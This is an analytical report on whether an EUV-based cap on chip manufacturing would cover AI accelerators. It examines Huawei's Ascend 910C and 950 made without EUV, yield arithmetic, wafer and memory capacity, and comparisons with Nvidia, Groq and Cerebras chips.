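Which foundry made a 910C hardly matters for a dividing line based on EUV. TSMC's N7 uses no EUV, and it is the most likely source of wafers sold simply as "7 nm", because N7+ had no customer apart from Huawei and N6 is sold under its own name. The line would then miss a 910C with TSMC dies, just as it would miss one with SMIC dies. However, a 910C with TSMC dies can't show whether China could make such a chip alone.

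The 950 is better evidence on that question. Its dies are a new design of a different size, with number formats that the 910C lacks, so Huawei can't have taken them from the old stockpile. If TSMC has stopped, another foundry must have made them, and no Chinese foundry has EUV machines in production. This argument by elimination would fail if there were a second secret supplier, but it is still a good reason to think that the 950 was made in China without EUV, whichever SMIC process it uses.

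SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group on the government's orders, according to STEEL Team and colleagues, so it may not remain the only candidate to make future Ascend dies.

### The dispute over N+3

After its teardown of the Kirin 9030, TechInsights concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. It expected an accelerator's much larger dies to yield poorly because the process was new and limited by DUV. It acknowledged that China might continue anyway out of national pride, but without commercial success.

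Later accounts say the 950 is made on that process. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* states that SMIC makes the 950PR on N+3, without EUV. Epoch AI places the compute dies of both the 950 and its successor, the 960, on N+3. Neither source cites a teardown. STEEL Team and colleagues, who examined N+3 in June, said only that the process might be used for Ascend accelerators.

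The most detailed published tests of a 950PR don't show how its compute dies were printed either, because they measured only the timing of memory reads. Shan and Patel ran a small program on each core in turn and timed its reads, each of which supplied the address of the next. Cores on the same die should have similar delays for the same addresses. The timings fell into two clear groups, which confirms that the chip has two compute dies.

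TechInsights' objection depends on size, and Huawei changed the size. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies shrinks exponentially with area. Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimetre Kirin phone chip. Assume that 70 percent of those work. At the same defect rate only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, since

0.70^(800/137) ≈ 0.12.

The same formula gives 35 percent for a die of 400 square millimetres. A 950 also has about 800 square millimetres of compute silicon, but it is split between two dies, which Huawei can test before pairing them. Splitting the chip thus nearly triples the usable share of the wafer. The 70 percent is assumed rather than measured, so the comparison is more meaningful than the individual percentages.

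Some faulty dies can still be sold. An accelerator consists largely of identical cores, so a company can switch off a broken one and sell the chip as a slower model. Shan and Patel found many variants of Huawei's 950 with different core counts and cache sizes. They say at least some of these variants exist because only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, while the rest have defects, use too much power or run too slowly. Huawei pairs the weaker memory with the weaker compute dies.

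That finding gives TechInsights some support on yield, but its forecast looks wrong about whether Huawei would build and sell such a chip anyway. Epoch AI puts the 950PR in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, perhaps before TechInsights published its forecast. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed orders, and that strong demand has raised the 950PR's price by about 20 percent. These customers have little access to Nvidia's chips, so N+3 doesn't have to match TSMC on cost to be worth using.

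The best evidence supports N+3 for both versions of the 950, but it is weaker than a teardown, and N+2 remains possible. Which process was used would not affect a cap defined by EUV, which covers neither, or one defined as "7 nm and below", which covers both. It would affect a cap set at a transistor density between those of the two processes.

### What Huawei's chips are used for

Huawei's Ascend chips are mostly used for inference, which means running trained models. Over the Lunar New Year of 2025, just after the Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous, Huawei switched on 1,024 Ascend 910B chips at its Gui'an data centre and installed more than 3,000 within three days, according to Wallstreetcn's *华为AI芯片来时的路*, an article drawn from a new book on the Ascend programme. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba and Tencent's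 cloud services offered the model within hours.

Training has gone less smoothly. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI tells this story as a failure of Huawei's immature software, which says little about the silicon. Huawei had more success with its own models. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra, with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens of text with 8,192 Ascend chips. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which makes

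6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

By mid-2026 Ascend chips had also done part of the training of a much larger DeepSeek model. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports a Shenzhen government announcement that a cluster of 1,000 910Cs had adjusted all of the model's parameters. The cluster is about 790 H100-equivalents. Post-training refines an existing model and usually takes far less computing than pre-training, which builds one from scratch. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training. Because many 910Cs contain TSMC dies, this case also doesn't establish what SMIC's silicon can do.

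DeepSeek's next model could answer that. In November 2026 STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to train V5 on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026) seems to carry the same report, citing several people in the supply chain and specifying pre-training. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, gives the chip as the Ascend 950 and the year as 2027. So far this is a plan described by unnamed people, and the R2 attempt also began as a plan.

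DeepSeek appears to be preparing, however. On 30 September it released Ascend versions of several of its low-level software libraries. Shan and Patel expect the company to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. If V5 goes ahead as reported, a leading developer will have pre-trained its main model on accelerators that a cap on EUV chips wouldn't cover.

### Nvidia, Groq and Cerebras

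Until a few years ago, developers outside China routinely used AI accelerators made without EUV. OpenAI trained GPT-3, published in 2020, on Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm chip with a TPP of 2,000. TSMC made the V100's successor, the 2020 A100, on N7 using only DUV machines. Its die is 826 square millimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. The A100 performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, or about 0.32 H100-equivalents.

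Meta trained the largest of its first LLaMA models on 2,048 A100s in about three weeks. SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used around 25,000 A100s, or about 7,900 H100-equivalents, to train GPT-4. So a cap on EUV chips in those years would not have affected the best-known language models. Pangu Ultra needed about 20 times as many operations as the largest of those LLaMA models.

Nvidia's A100 is no longer used for frontier training, but it still shows what a fab can produce without EUV. It was made on TSMC's N7, an ordinary commercial process with good yields, and Nvidia left N7 only because a better process became available. This makes it hard to argue that SMIC's customers are a special case in making AI accelerators without EUV.

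A cap on 7 nm chips would cover the A100 but not Groq's first chip, which has a 25 by 29 mm die. GlobalFoundries, which gave up on nodes below 12 nm, made the Groq chip on a 14 nm process. Groq quotes 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 750 × 8 = 6,000. The chip's 409,600 multiply-accumulate units each perform two operations per clock cycle, so at 900 MHz they perform 737 trillion operations per second, roughly matching Groq's figure. Even with the lower figure, the TPP is about 5,900, well above the A100's 4,992.

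This is a striking result for a chip on a process two generations older than the A100's, but it depends on the number format. At 16 bits, Groq's chip performs only 188 trillion operations per second and scores 3,008, well below the A100. The US formula still gives Groq's chip 6,000, which overstates its performance on work that needs longer numbers.

Groq also saved area by leaving out HBM. The chip keeps its data in about 230 megabytes of very fast memory on the die. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, so storing the parameters alone requires more than 300 of these chips. Groq sold the chips for inference, and they would be a poor choice for training a large model.

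Cerebras's first Wafer Scale Engine, from 2019, is a single square of silicon, about 215 mm on a side, that takes up most of a wafer. TSMC made it on a 16 nm process. A lithography machine can't print an area this large in one exposure, so it prints the same block 84 times, as it would for ordinary chips. Extra wires connect the blocks across the gaps where a saw would normally cut. Defects are certain on a piece this size, so the design includes spare cores and routes data around the broken ones.

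Cerebras didn't advertise a peak speed for this chip, but it can be estimated from a physics simulation that a team ran on one in 2020. The simulation reached 0.86 petaflops, which the team put at about a third of the machine's peak. The peak would then be around 2.6 petaflops, largely in 16-bit arithmetic, and the TPP about 41,000. That is more than eight A100s or 2.6 H100s, on a process that most proposals would leave unrestricted. A process-node threshold would have to rise to 16 nm to cover both Groq and Cerebras, and it would then also cover a great many chips unrelated to AI.

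### How designers make up for larger transistors

A chip's peak speed depends on how many multipliers it has and how fast they run. An older process has larger transistors, so fewer multipliers fit into a square millimetre, and each usually uses more power at the same speed. But the designer still chooses how much silicon to use and can influence the size of each multiplier. Dividing TPP by area shows how much these choices matter.

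| Accelerator | Process | Compute silicon | TPP | H100-equivalents | TPP per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, first wafer | TSMC 16 nm | 46,225 mm² | about 41,000 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Groq, first chip | GlobalFoundries 14 nm | 725 mm² | 6,000 | 0.38 | 8.3 |
| Nvidia V100 | TSMC 12 nm | 815 mm² | 2,000 | 0.13 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia A100 | TSMC N7 | 826 mm² | 4,992 | 0.32 | 6.0 |
| Ascend 910C | TSMC 7 nm or SMIC | about 1,330 mm² | about 12,500 | 0.79 | 9.4 |
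| Ascend 950 | SMIC, most likely N+3 | about 800 mm² | 8,000 | 0.51 | 10 |
| Nvidia H100 | TSMC 5 nm family, with EUV | 814 mm² | 15,824 | 1 | 19.4 |

The last column doesn't follow the node names. Groq's 14 nm chip delivers more performance per square millimetre than the A100, and the Cerebras wafer delivers very little because much of its area is used for memory and connections between its cores. Among these chips, only the H100 stands out, at nearly twice the 950's figure. Density can't explain all of that gap, because TSMC's N5 is just over 20 percent denser than N+3. The rest must come from things like clock speed, power and the design of the arithmetic units.

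The easiest way to make an accelerator faster is to use shorter numbers. To multiply two *n*-bit numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, which makes *n*² small products, so halving the length cuts the multiplier to about a quarter of its size. Groq's chip comes close to this ratio, with four times as many operations at 8 bits as at 16. Most accelerators only double their speed, partly because the wires and memory that feed the multipliers don't shrink as fast.

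The 950 relies heavily on low-precision arithmetic. Its TPP is lower than the 910C's, but it supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. On a model that uses the 8-bit format, the 950 can reach 1,000 trillion operations per second, while the 910C has to use 16-bit arithmetic, at about 780 trillion. Only models that tolerate the lower precision benefit. Developers are also moving to lower precision on Nvidia's chips, so the gain does little to close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia.

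Adding silicon raises computing power in any number format. The largest die that a lithography machine can print is about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more silicon put several dies into one package. The 910C has 63 percent more compute silicon than an H100 and 79 percent of its TPP. Huawei plans to give the 960 twice the 950's computing power, for a TPP of 16,000, just above the H100's. Epoch AI expects SMIC to use N+3 again for the 960, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more of them, and it calls Huawei's plans largely "a packaging roadmap". Wallstreetcn's *华为“韬定律”新进展* reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved the first version of the 960 forward by nine months, to the first quarter of 2027. If Huawei keeps that date, it will have matched the H100's TPP without EUV about five years after Nvidia launched the H100.

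The last resort is to use more chips. Xu openly presented this as Huawei's strategy, telling customers that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time" and that the company would build its systems around the nodes it could get. Huawei's 384-chip machine is equivalent to about 303 H100s, and its peak 16-bit speed exceeds that of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, according to xpu.pub. By September 2026, Huawei had installed more than 1,000 such machines, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

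Adding chips helps only if they spend their time computing rather than waiting for each other. In the 384-chip machine, all the chips can communicate at full speed simultaneously. Huawei's next machine, the Atlas 950, is planned to link up to 8,192 chips, which is too many for such a network, according to Epoch AI. Huawei instead arranges them in layers, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and 8 pods to a machine. Neighbouring chips have fast, direct links, but data for distant chips must pass through shared connections that can become congested.

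Mixture-of-experts models suit this layout because each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so Huawei can spread the sub-networks over many weak chips and send short messages between them. Other work will run well below the system's peak speed. In July 2026 Huawei showed a working Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips, which Wallstreetcn lists at 1,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. On paper, the full version would equal about 4,100 H100s, or roughly half the computing power of the cluster that reportedly trained GPT-4.

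## What making accelerators without EUV costs in yield, output and energy

The best argument for drawing the line at EUV is that companies can make accelerators without it, but perhaps too few to matter. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, with the power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's share would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power, or 6 percent at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei. If the lack of EUV explained this gap, a cap on EUV chips would miss only a small share of the world's new computing power, which would probably be acceptable in a treaty.

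The lack of EUV explains some of Huawei's disadvantage, because a fab without it needs more steps, ruins more dies and makes chips that use more electricity per operation. But Huawei is also short of memory, and its designs get less performance from each square millimetre of silicon than Nvidia's do. Other companies that turned to DUV to escape a cap wouldn't necessarily have those two problems.

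### Why defects hurt large dies most

A stray particle or a broken line in the wrong place can kill a die. Suppose a process leaves D fatal defects per square centimetre, and they land at random. A die of area A then has A × D defects on average. To find the chance that it has none, divide the die into *n* tiny patches, each with a chance of A × D / *n* of containing a defect. The chance that every patch is clean is (1 − A × D / *n*)ⁿ, and as the patches shrink this approaches

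yield = exp(−A × D).

Large dies also leave more unused space along the wafer's round edge. A common approximation for the number of dies that fit on a 300 mm wafer is 70,686 / A − 942 / √(2A), where A is the die's area in square millimetres. The table applies both formulas to a phone chip the size of the Kirin 9030 and to the compute dies of two Ascends. The defect densities are illustrative, not measurements from any fab.

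| Die | Candidates per wafer | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Good dies | Yield at 0.2 defects per cm² | Good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 140 mm² | 450 | 87% | 391 | 76% | 340 |
| Ascend 950 die, 400 mm² | 143 | 67% | 96 | 45% | 64 |
| Ascend 910C die, 665 mm² | 80 | 51% | 41 | 26% | 21 |

Doubling the defect density reduces the number of good phone dies by 13 percent and the number of good 910C dies by almost half. A process that yields well enough for phone chips can therefore still yield poorly for accelerators. The formula slightly underestimates the yield of large dies, because real defects tend to cluster and several often hit the same die. It also leaves out the partly broken accelerators that companies sell as slower models.

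Multipatterning raises the defect density, D, because it uses more masks. By TSMC's comparison, N5 would have needed about 42 percent more masks without EUV. If fatal defects grow in proportion to masks, a D of 0.1 per cm² rises to 0.14, and the yield of a 665 mm² die falls from 51 to 39 percent, so the fab loses nearly a quarter of its good accelerator dies. That loss is significant but much smaller than the gap between Huawei and Nvidia.

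SMIC's actual yields are probably worse than this, though nobody outside the company seems to know them well. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says SMIC's 5 nm process is 40–50 percent more expensive than TSMC's, with yields "as low as 20 percent". It doesn't give the die size, and the yield figure is hard to interpret without it. A 20 percent yield implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre on a 910C die but 1.15 on a phone chip, which would be a very poor result. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a US congressional committee, also expected very low yields at 5 nm without EUV.

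Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025) attribute poor yields on SMIC's 7nm-class processes to immaturity, export controls and the difficulty of making large dies. Only some of these problems come from lithography, and the processes should mature with practice. Epoch AI's example of a Kirin chip with a 70 percent yield corresponds to a defect density of 0.26, used below as a pessimistic case.

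Poor yields also matter less to a fab with state support. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) judged that China's advanced logic fabs would lose money without subsidies, but that the sums were tiny compared with what China had spent on electric cars, steel and solar power. Designers can also help by using smaller dies and advanced packaging, as Huawei did with the 950. TechInsights doubted that SMIC's N+3 could make viable data-centre chips, but its *The $100 Billion Question* argues that these design choices would give Chinese companies "reasonable yields, large volumes, and commercial viability".

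### From wafers to Ascend chips

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a line processing 10,000 wafers a month would produce about 5 million working 910C dies a year (120,000 wafers × 41 dies). Each chip uses two dies, so that is enough for 2.5 million chips, or about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, output would be half that. A modest production line could therefore exceed Huawei's estimated output for 2026 if it made only these dies and had enough memory for the chips.

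Estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of three or more. Unnamed sources told Nikkei in February that the country made fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast 60,000 a month in 2026 for SMIC alone at 7 nm and below, and call this conservative. That may be too high, because Tom's Hardware gives a similar 50,000–60,000 for all processes at 22 nm and below, a much wider group. The gap may also be partly because Nikkei's sources described output, while the others estimated capacity.

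According to TrendForce (2025), the Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026 and that three new plants dedicated to Huawei could eventually out-produce SMIC's comparable lines. The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production* reports that Huawei told the newspaper it had no plans for its own plants. Hua Hong, which is licensing SMIC's processes, will make only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to a forecast in heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

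The forecasts for Ascend chips look even more scattered, partly because some count dies and others count chips. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* (2025) reports a plan for up to 1.6 million dies, enough for only 800,000 two-die chips. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips would require 3 million dies.

| What the estimate covers in 2026 | Figure | Source and method |
|---|---|---|
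| China's advanced output in February | Under 20,000 wafers a month | Reuters, from Nikkei's unnamed sources |
| SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 60,000 wafers a month | Patel and colleagues, a forecast from September 2025 |
| Huawei's planned Ascend dies | Up to 1.6 million | KrASIA, from people familiar with the plan |
| Ascend 950PR production | About 750,000 chips | Tom's Hardware, a reported company target |
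| 910Cs that Chinese-made HBM could supply | 250,000–300,000 chips | Patel and colleagues, a model of memory output |
| All Ascend chips | 1.5 million | Epoch AI, adding up each source of memory |

The yield formula can help check whether SMIC could make the 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's figure. In the pessimistic case of 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a wafer gives about 50 good 950 dies or 14 good 910C dies, so SMIC would need roughly 103,000 wafers a year, or 8,600 a month. Leftover TSMC dies would reduce this number, and packaging losses would increase it.

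If SMIC can make 60,000 advanced wafers a month, that is a seventh of its capacity, and logic chip production is clearly not the constraint. If all of China can make fewer than 20,000, that is over 40 percent of the total, and the Ascends have to compete for capacity. Thirty million phone chips would take another 8,000 wafers a month at the same defect density. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, another Chinese accelerator designer, also wants SMIC's help to reach 500,000 chips in 2026.

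SMIC also takes longer to produce chips, with Tom's Hardware reporting a JP Morgan estimate of about eight months for an Ascend to go from bare wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC. Once full, a slow line can deliver as many wafers a month as a fast one. But if it starts 10,000 wafers a month, it has 80,000 in progress instead of 30,000, and its engineers wait much longer to learn whether a fix has worked. New capacity also takes longer to increase output, and wafers that SMIC started after April 2026 won't become finished Ascends until 2027.

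### Memory as the tighter limit

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues argued in September 2025 that HBM, not logic, would limit Huawei's output. They estimated that China would make enough HBM in 2026 for at most 300,000 910Cs, whereas its logic fabs could have supported more than 5 million. Until then, Huawei had relied on foreign HBM. Chinese buyers had acquired 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung supplied 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of US controls and their enforcement.

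China's behaviour in trade talks supports them. According to the same article, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC. They probably did not see DUV as China's tightest constraint.

They also predicted that without more foreign HBM Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, but half of those are 950PRs, which it thinks use a slower kind of memory that Patel, Kourabi and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. That leaves only about 750,000 chips with HBM, so the forecast about HBM has held up better than the one about Ascends.

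Some evidence suggests that logic, rather than memory, was still the bottleneck. One person told Nikkei that SMIC's bottleneck was still "the quality and quantity of the output", according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it couldn't keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, though the shortage could have been in either memory or logic. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that SMIC's co-CEO said in November that the industry expected a severe capacity crunch in 2027. Logic may well become the tighter limit again, but memory seems to have been the main one in 2026.

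### What explains Nvidia's lead

By Epoch AI's totals, Nvidia's chips have 26 times the combined computing power of Huawei's. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and its average chip has almost seven times the computing power.

The difference in output comes mostly from memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, if Huawei's supply includes only Chinese-made HBM, and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much computing, but Huawei's stockpile, smuggling and use of slower memory reduce the gap to 26 times. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues attribute the HBM shortage to the equipment and time needed to convert ordinary memory lines, rather than to a lack of EUV.

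Lithography explains more of the difference per chip, but still only part of it. Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 petaflops at 4-bit precision, 6.75 times the Ascend 950's 2 petaflops. The B300 has two compute dies of nearly the maximum size, which give it about twice as much silicon as the 950. The B300's process belongs to the same TSMC family as the H100's, and N5 is about 1.2 times as dense as N+3. Silicon area and density together explain a factor of about 2.4. The remaining factor of 2.8 must come from power, clock speed and the design of the arithmetic units.

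This division is inexact. Huawei probably chose small dies to improve yield, so part of the difference in silicon also comes from lacking EUV. Lithography's share of the gap is also growing, because Nvidia's newer Rubin chips use a TSMC process with twice the density of N+3. Still, if Huawei could print at N5's density and changed nothing else, its chips would gain only about a fifth in computing power.

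The American Enterprise Institute puts China's capacity at 1–2 percent of that of the "US-led chip ecosystem", a larger group than Nvidia alone. McGuire compared single chips in November 2025 and put China's best at 20 percent of the best American one. Neither comparison separates the effect of lithography from other factors.

### Energy per operation

Two of Nvidia's accelerators give a rough idea of how much energy a newer process saves. The company rates the A100 at 400 watts and the H100 at up to 700. Dividing by their dense 16-bit speeds gives

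400 / 312 ≈ 1.3 picojoules per operation for the A100, and

700 / 989 ≈ 0.7 for the H100,

where a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. TSMC made the A100 without EUV and the H100 with it, but Nvidia also redesigned the chip in between, so the process accounts for only part of that factor of 1.8.

Comparisons with Huawei have the same problem. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei's 384-chip machine uses 2.6 times as much energy per operation as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system. But Huawei's machine also has 14 optical transceivers for every chip, which use power regardless of the node the chips are made on. In phones, STEEL Team and colleagues compared the Kirin 9030's fastest core, which draws 4.5 watts, with a low-power Apple core that is 20 percent faster and draws 1 watt. They attribute the fivefold difference in efficiency partly to N+3 and partly to Huawei's core designs.

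Using two or three times as much electricity makes computing more expensive, but it doesn't stop anyone who can get the power. Moving data is a more serious problem. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, explained it in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between nearby chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. An older node fits less computing on each chip, so a model has to be spread over more chips, and more of its data moves over the slower connections.

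For example, he said that when running large DeepSeek and Kimi models at 100 tokens a second, Blackwell chips outperform the previous generation, Hopper, by about 20 times, although their raw speeds differ by only two or three times. Measuring in H100-equivalents therefore overstates the performance of chips from older nodes. However, Hopper and Blackwell share a process node, so the gap in this example comes from networks and chip design. He thinks designers could bring some of those improvements, but not all, back to 7 nm.

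### Counting EUV machines

Instead of classifying chips, a treaty could try to limit AI computing by counting EUV machines. Dylan Patel estimated how many machines it takes to equip a gigawatt of data centres with Nvidia's Rubin:

1. The chips need about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, each with 20 EUV exposures, for 1.1 million exposures.
2. Another 6,000 wafers at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to about 2 million.
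3. A machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, which makes about 590,000 exposures a year.
4. So a gigawatt takes about 3.5 machines working for a year, or roughly 27,000 machine-hours.

The world has 250 to 300 EUV machines, by his estimate. If all of them were used only for AI hardware, they could equip 70 to 85 gigawatts of capacity a year. He put OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 at about two gigawatts. The number of machines does limit production, but the limit is so far above actual production that it hardly constrains anyone.

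Capping the number of EUV machines would limit AI chip production only loosely, because each machine can print so many chips. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a wafer holds about 28 good H100 dies. With 14 EUV layers, as on N5, it spends about 11 minutes in EUV machines, or 24 seconds per good die. One machine could therefore print the compute dies for about 1.2 million H100s a year. About 20 machines could print enough to match the computing power of Nvidia's entire 2026 output, not counting the memory. A treaty limiting production to a million H100-equivalents a year could allow less than one machine, but making phone chips would take many more. To enforce a tighter limit, inspectors would have to check the masks to see what each machine prints.

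Machine counts are even looser for DUV. McGuire reports that China bought 90 immersion machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The American Enterprise Institute gives each one a ceiling of 2.4 million exposures a year, which assumes that it never stops. Spread over the 87 or so masks of TSMC's N7, that makes

90 × 2.4 million / 87 ≈ 2.5 million wafers a year,

or about 207,000 a month. This is more than three times the highest estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity, from a single year's purchases. Many of the machines presumably make older chips, and a fab also needs etching and deposition equipment to match. The institute estimates that a 7nm-class wafer takes SMIC one and a half to two times as many scanner hours as TSMC needs with EUV. That is a considerable waste of machine time, but China has plenty of machines.

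### How much computing a cap on EUV would miss

As a fab does more with DUV, it gradually needs more masks, loses more dies and pays more for each one, but it can still make accelerators at 7 nm. Compared with a wafer of B300s made at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a wafer of Ascend 950s would deliver half as much 4-bit computing at the same defect density, and about a quarter as much at 0.26. A company with enough wafers can make up the difference by using two to four times as many.

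Every 10,000 wafers a month used for Ascend 950 dies would add between 1.5 million H100-equivalents a year, in the pessimistic case, and 2.9 million, at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. Even in the pessimistic case, SMIC could make 9 million a year, or 40 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026, if it used 60,000 wafers a month for Ascends. With 20,000 wafers a month, it could make 3 million. SMIC could also convert some of its older lines. Its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to 1.1 million 200-millimetre wafers a month, according to TrendForce, or about 490,000 of the 300-millimetre wafers that advanced chips use.

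Nvidia has no reason today to make its best chips at 7 nm, but a treaty that capped only EUV chips would increase demand for DUV wafers and make TSMC's older lines valuable. Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar case in the interview, in which EUV machines became the bottleneck and the world had about 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, a figure he guessed for the sake of argument. With a design as good as the 950 and 0.1 defects per square centimetre, that many wafers would yield about 44 million H100-equivalents a year, nearly twice Nvidia's 2026 output. Dylan Patel thought a large-scale return to 7 nm unlikely because the chips would perform so much worse in practice, but he accepted that it could happen if people wanted computing badly enough.

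The supply of memory would probably keep output well below 44 million. If all the HBM that Nvidia uses in 2026 went into chips with the Ascend's ratio of computing to memory, those chips would amount to 23 / 2.7 ≈ 8.5 million H100-equivalents. That is still over a third of Nvidia's output and almost ten times Huawei's. Designers could raise the total by giving each chip less HBM or by using slower memory. If DUV chips were not capped, the supply of HBM would limit the world's AI computing more than the lack of EUV would.

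## Nvidia accelerators and phone chips made on the same nodes

A cap on chips made with EUV would miss Huawei's Ascend chips and any others that foundries can make at 7 nm with older machines. It would also cover many chips unrelated to AI. TSMC makes both Nvidia's accelerators and most high-end phone processors on the same nodes, and the phone chips usually move to a new node first.

### Which chips reached each node first

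| TSMC family | Apple phone chips | Qualcomm and MediaTek phone chips | Nvidia data-centre GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | A12 (2018) | Snapdragon 855 (2018), Dimensity 1000 (2019) | A100 (2020) |
| 5 nm, including 4 nm variants | A14 (2020), A15 (2021), A16 (2022) | Dimensity 9000 (2021), Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 (2022) | Hopper (2022), Blackwell (2024) |
| 3 nm | A17 Pro (2023), A18 (2024), A19 (2025) | Snapdragon 8 Elite and Dimensity 9400 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |

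Nvidia's accelerators reached 7 nm and 5 nm two years after Apple's phone chips, and 3 nm three years after. Rubin seems to use the same 3 nm variant as recent iPhones. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) places Rubin on N3P, and TSMC began earning revenue from Apple's N3P chips in the third quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In the third quarter of 2023, 3 nm brought in 6 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue (TSMC, 2023). A cap on 3 nm chips at that time would have covered phone and laptop chips but no major AI accelerator.

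Die size helps explain why phone chips reach new nodes before Nvidia's accelerators. Defects are common early in a node's life, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the yield formula gives 66 percent for a phone chip the size of the Kirin 9030 and 9 percent for a die the size of the H100's. Apple's early orders are another reason. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Apple has taken more than half of every new node at launch since 20 nm in 2014, which paid for the period when TSMC was still learning to remove defects, and Nvidia then got a process that already worked well.

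Accelerators are closing the gap with phone chips, though. Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350X accelerators reached 3 nm in 2025. AMD's MI400 has compute dies on N2, TSMC's first 2 nm process, which entered volume production only at the end of 2025. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple to take 48 percent of N2, which would make it the first new node in a decade that Apple doesn't dominate. Samsung's first 2 nm product was still a phone chip, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

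Nvidia's older chips use processes that TSMC customised for Nvidia, 4N for Hopper and 4NP for Blackwell. 4N is different from N4, which TSMC sells to phone companies. For a cap, the customisation changes little except the name. According to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, TSMC counts its 4 nm variants, including Blackwell's, as part of the 5 nm generation. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* also groups 4N and 4NP with N5. A treaty that listed 4N and 4NP by name would not restrict phone chips, but Nvidia could order nearly the same process under another name or return to a standard one. It may have returned to a standard process with Rubin, since Chiam and colleagues call Rubin's process "3NP" in one place and N3P, a standard TSMC process, elsewhere.

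Counting EUV layers doesn't reliably separate AI accelerators from phone chips either. Apple's A17 Pro used N3B, TSMC's first 3 nm variant, which was expensive and had yield problems. Chiam and colleagues report that its replacement, N3E, has far fewer EUV layers. Google uses N3E for the TPU v7. A rule that became stricter with each EUV layer could therefore restrict an iPhone chip more than a data-centre accelerator.

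### What changes when a fab switches products

A fab that switches a 3 nm line from phone chips to accelerators needs a new mask set, and the dies become much larger. A wafer has room for about 450 dies the size of the Kirin but only 63 the size of the H100. Die area therefore helps identify accelerators, and US export law uses a related measure, the number of transistors. But designers can split an accelerator into smaller dies, as Huawei did with the Ascend 950.

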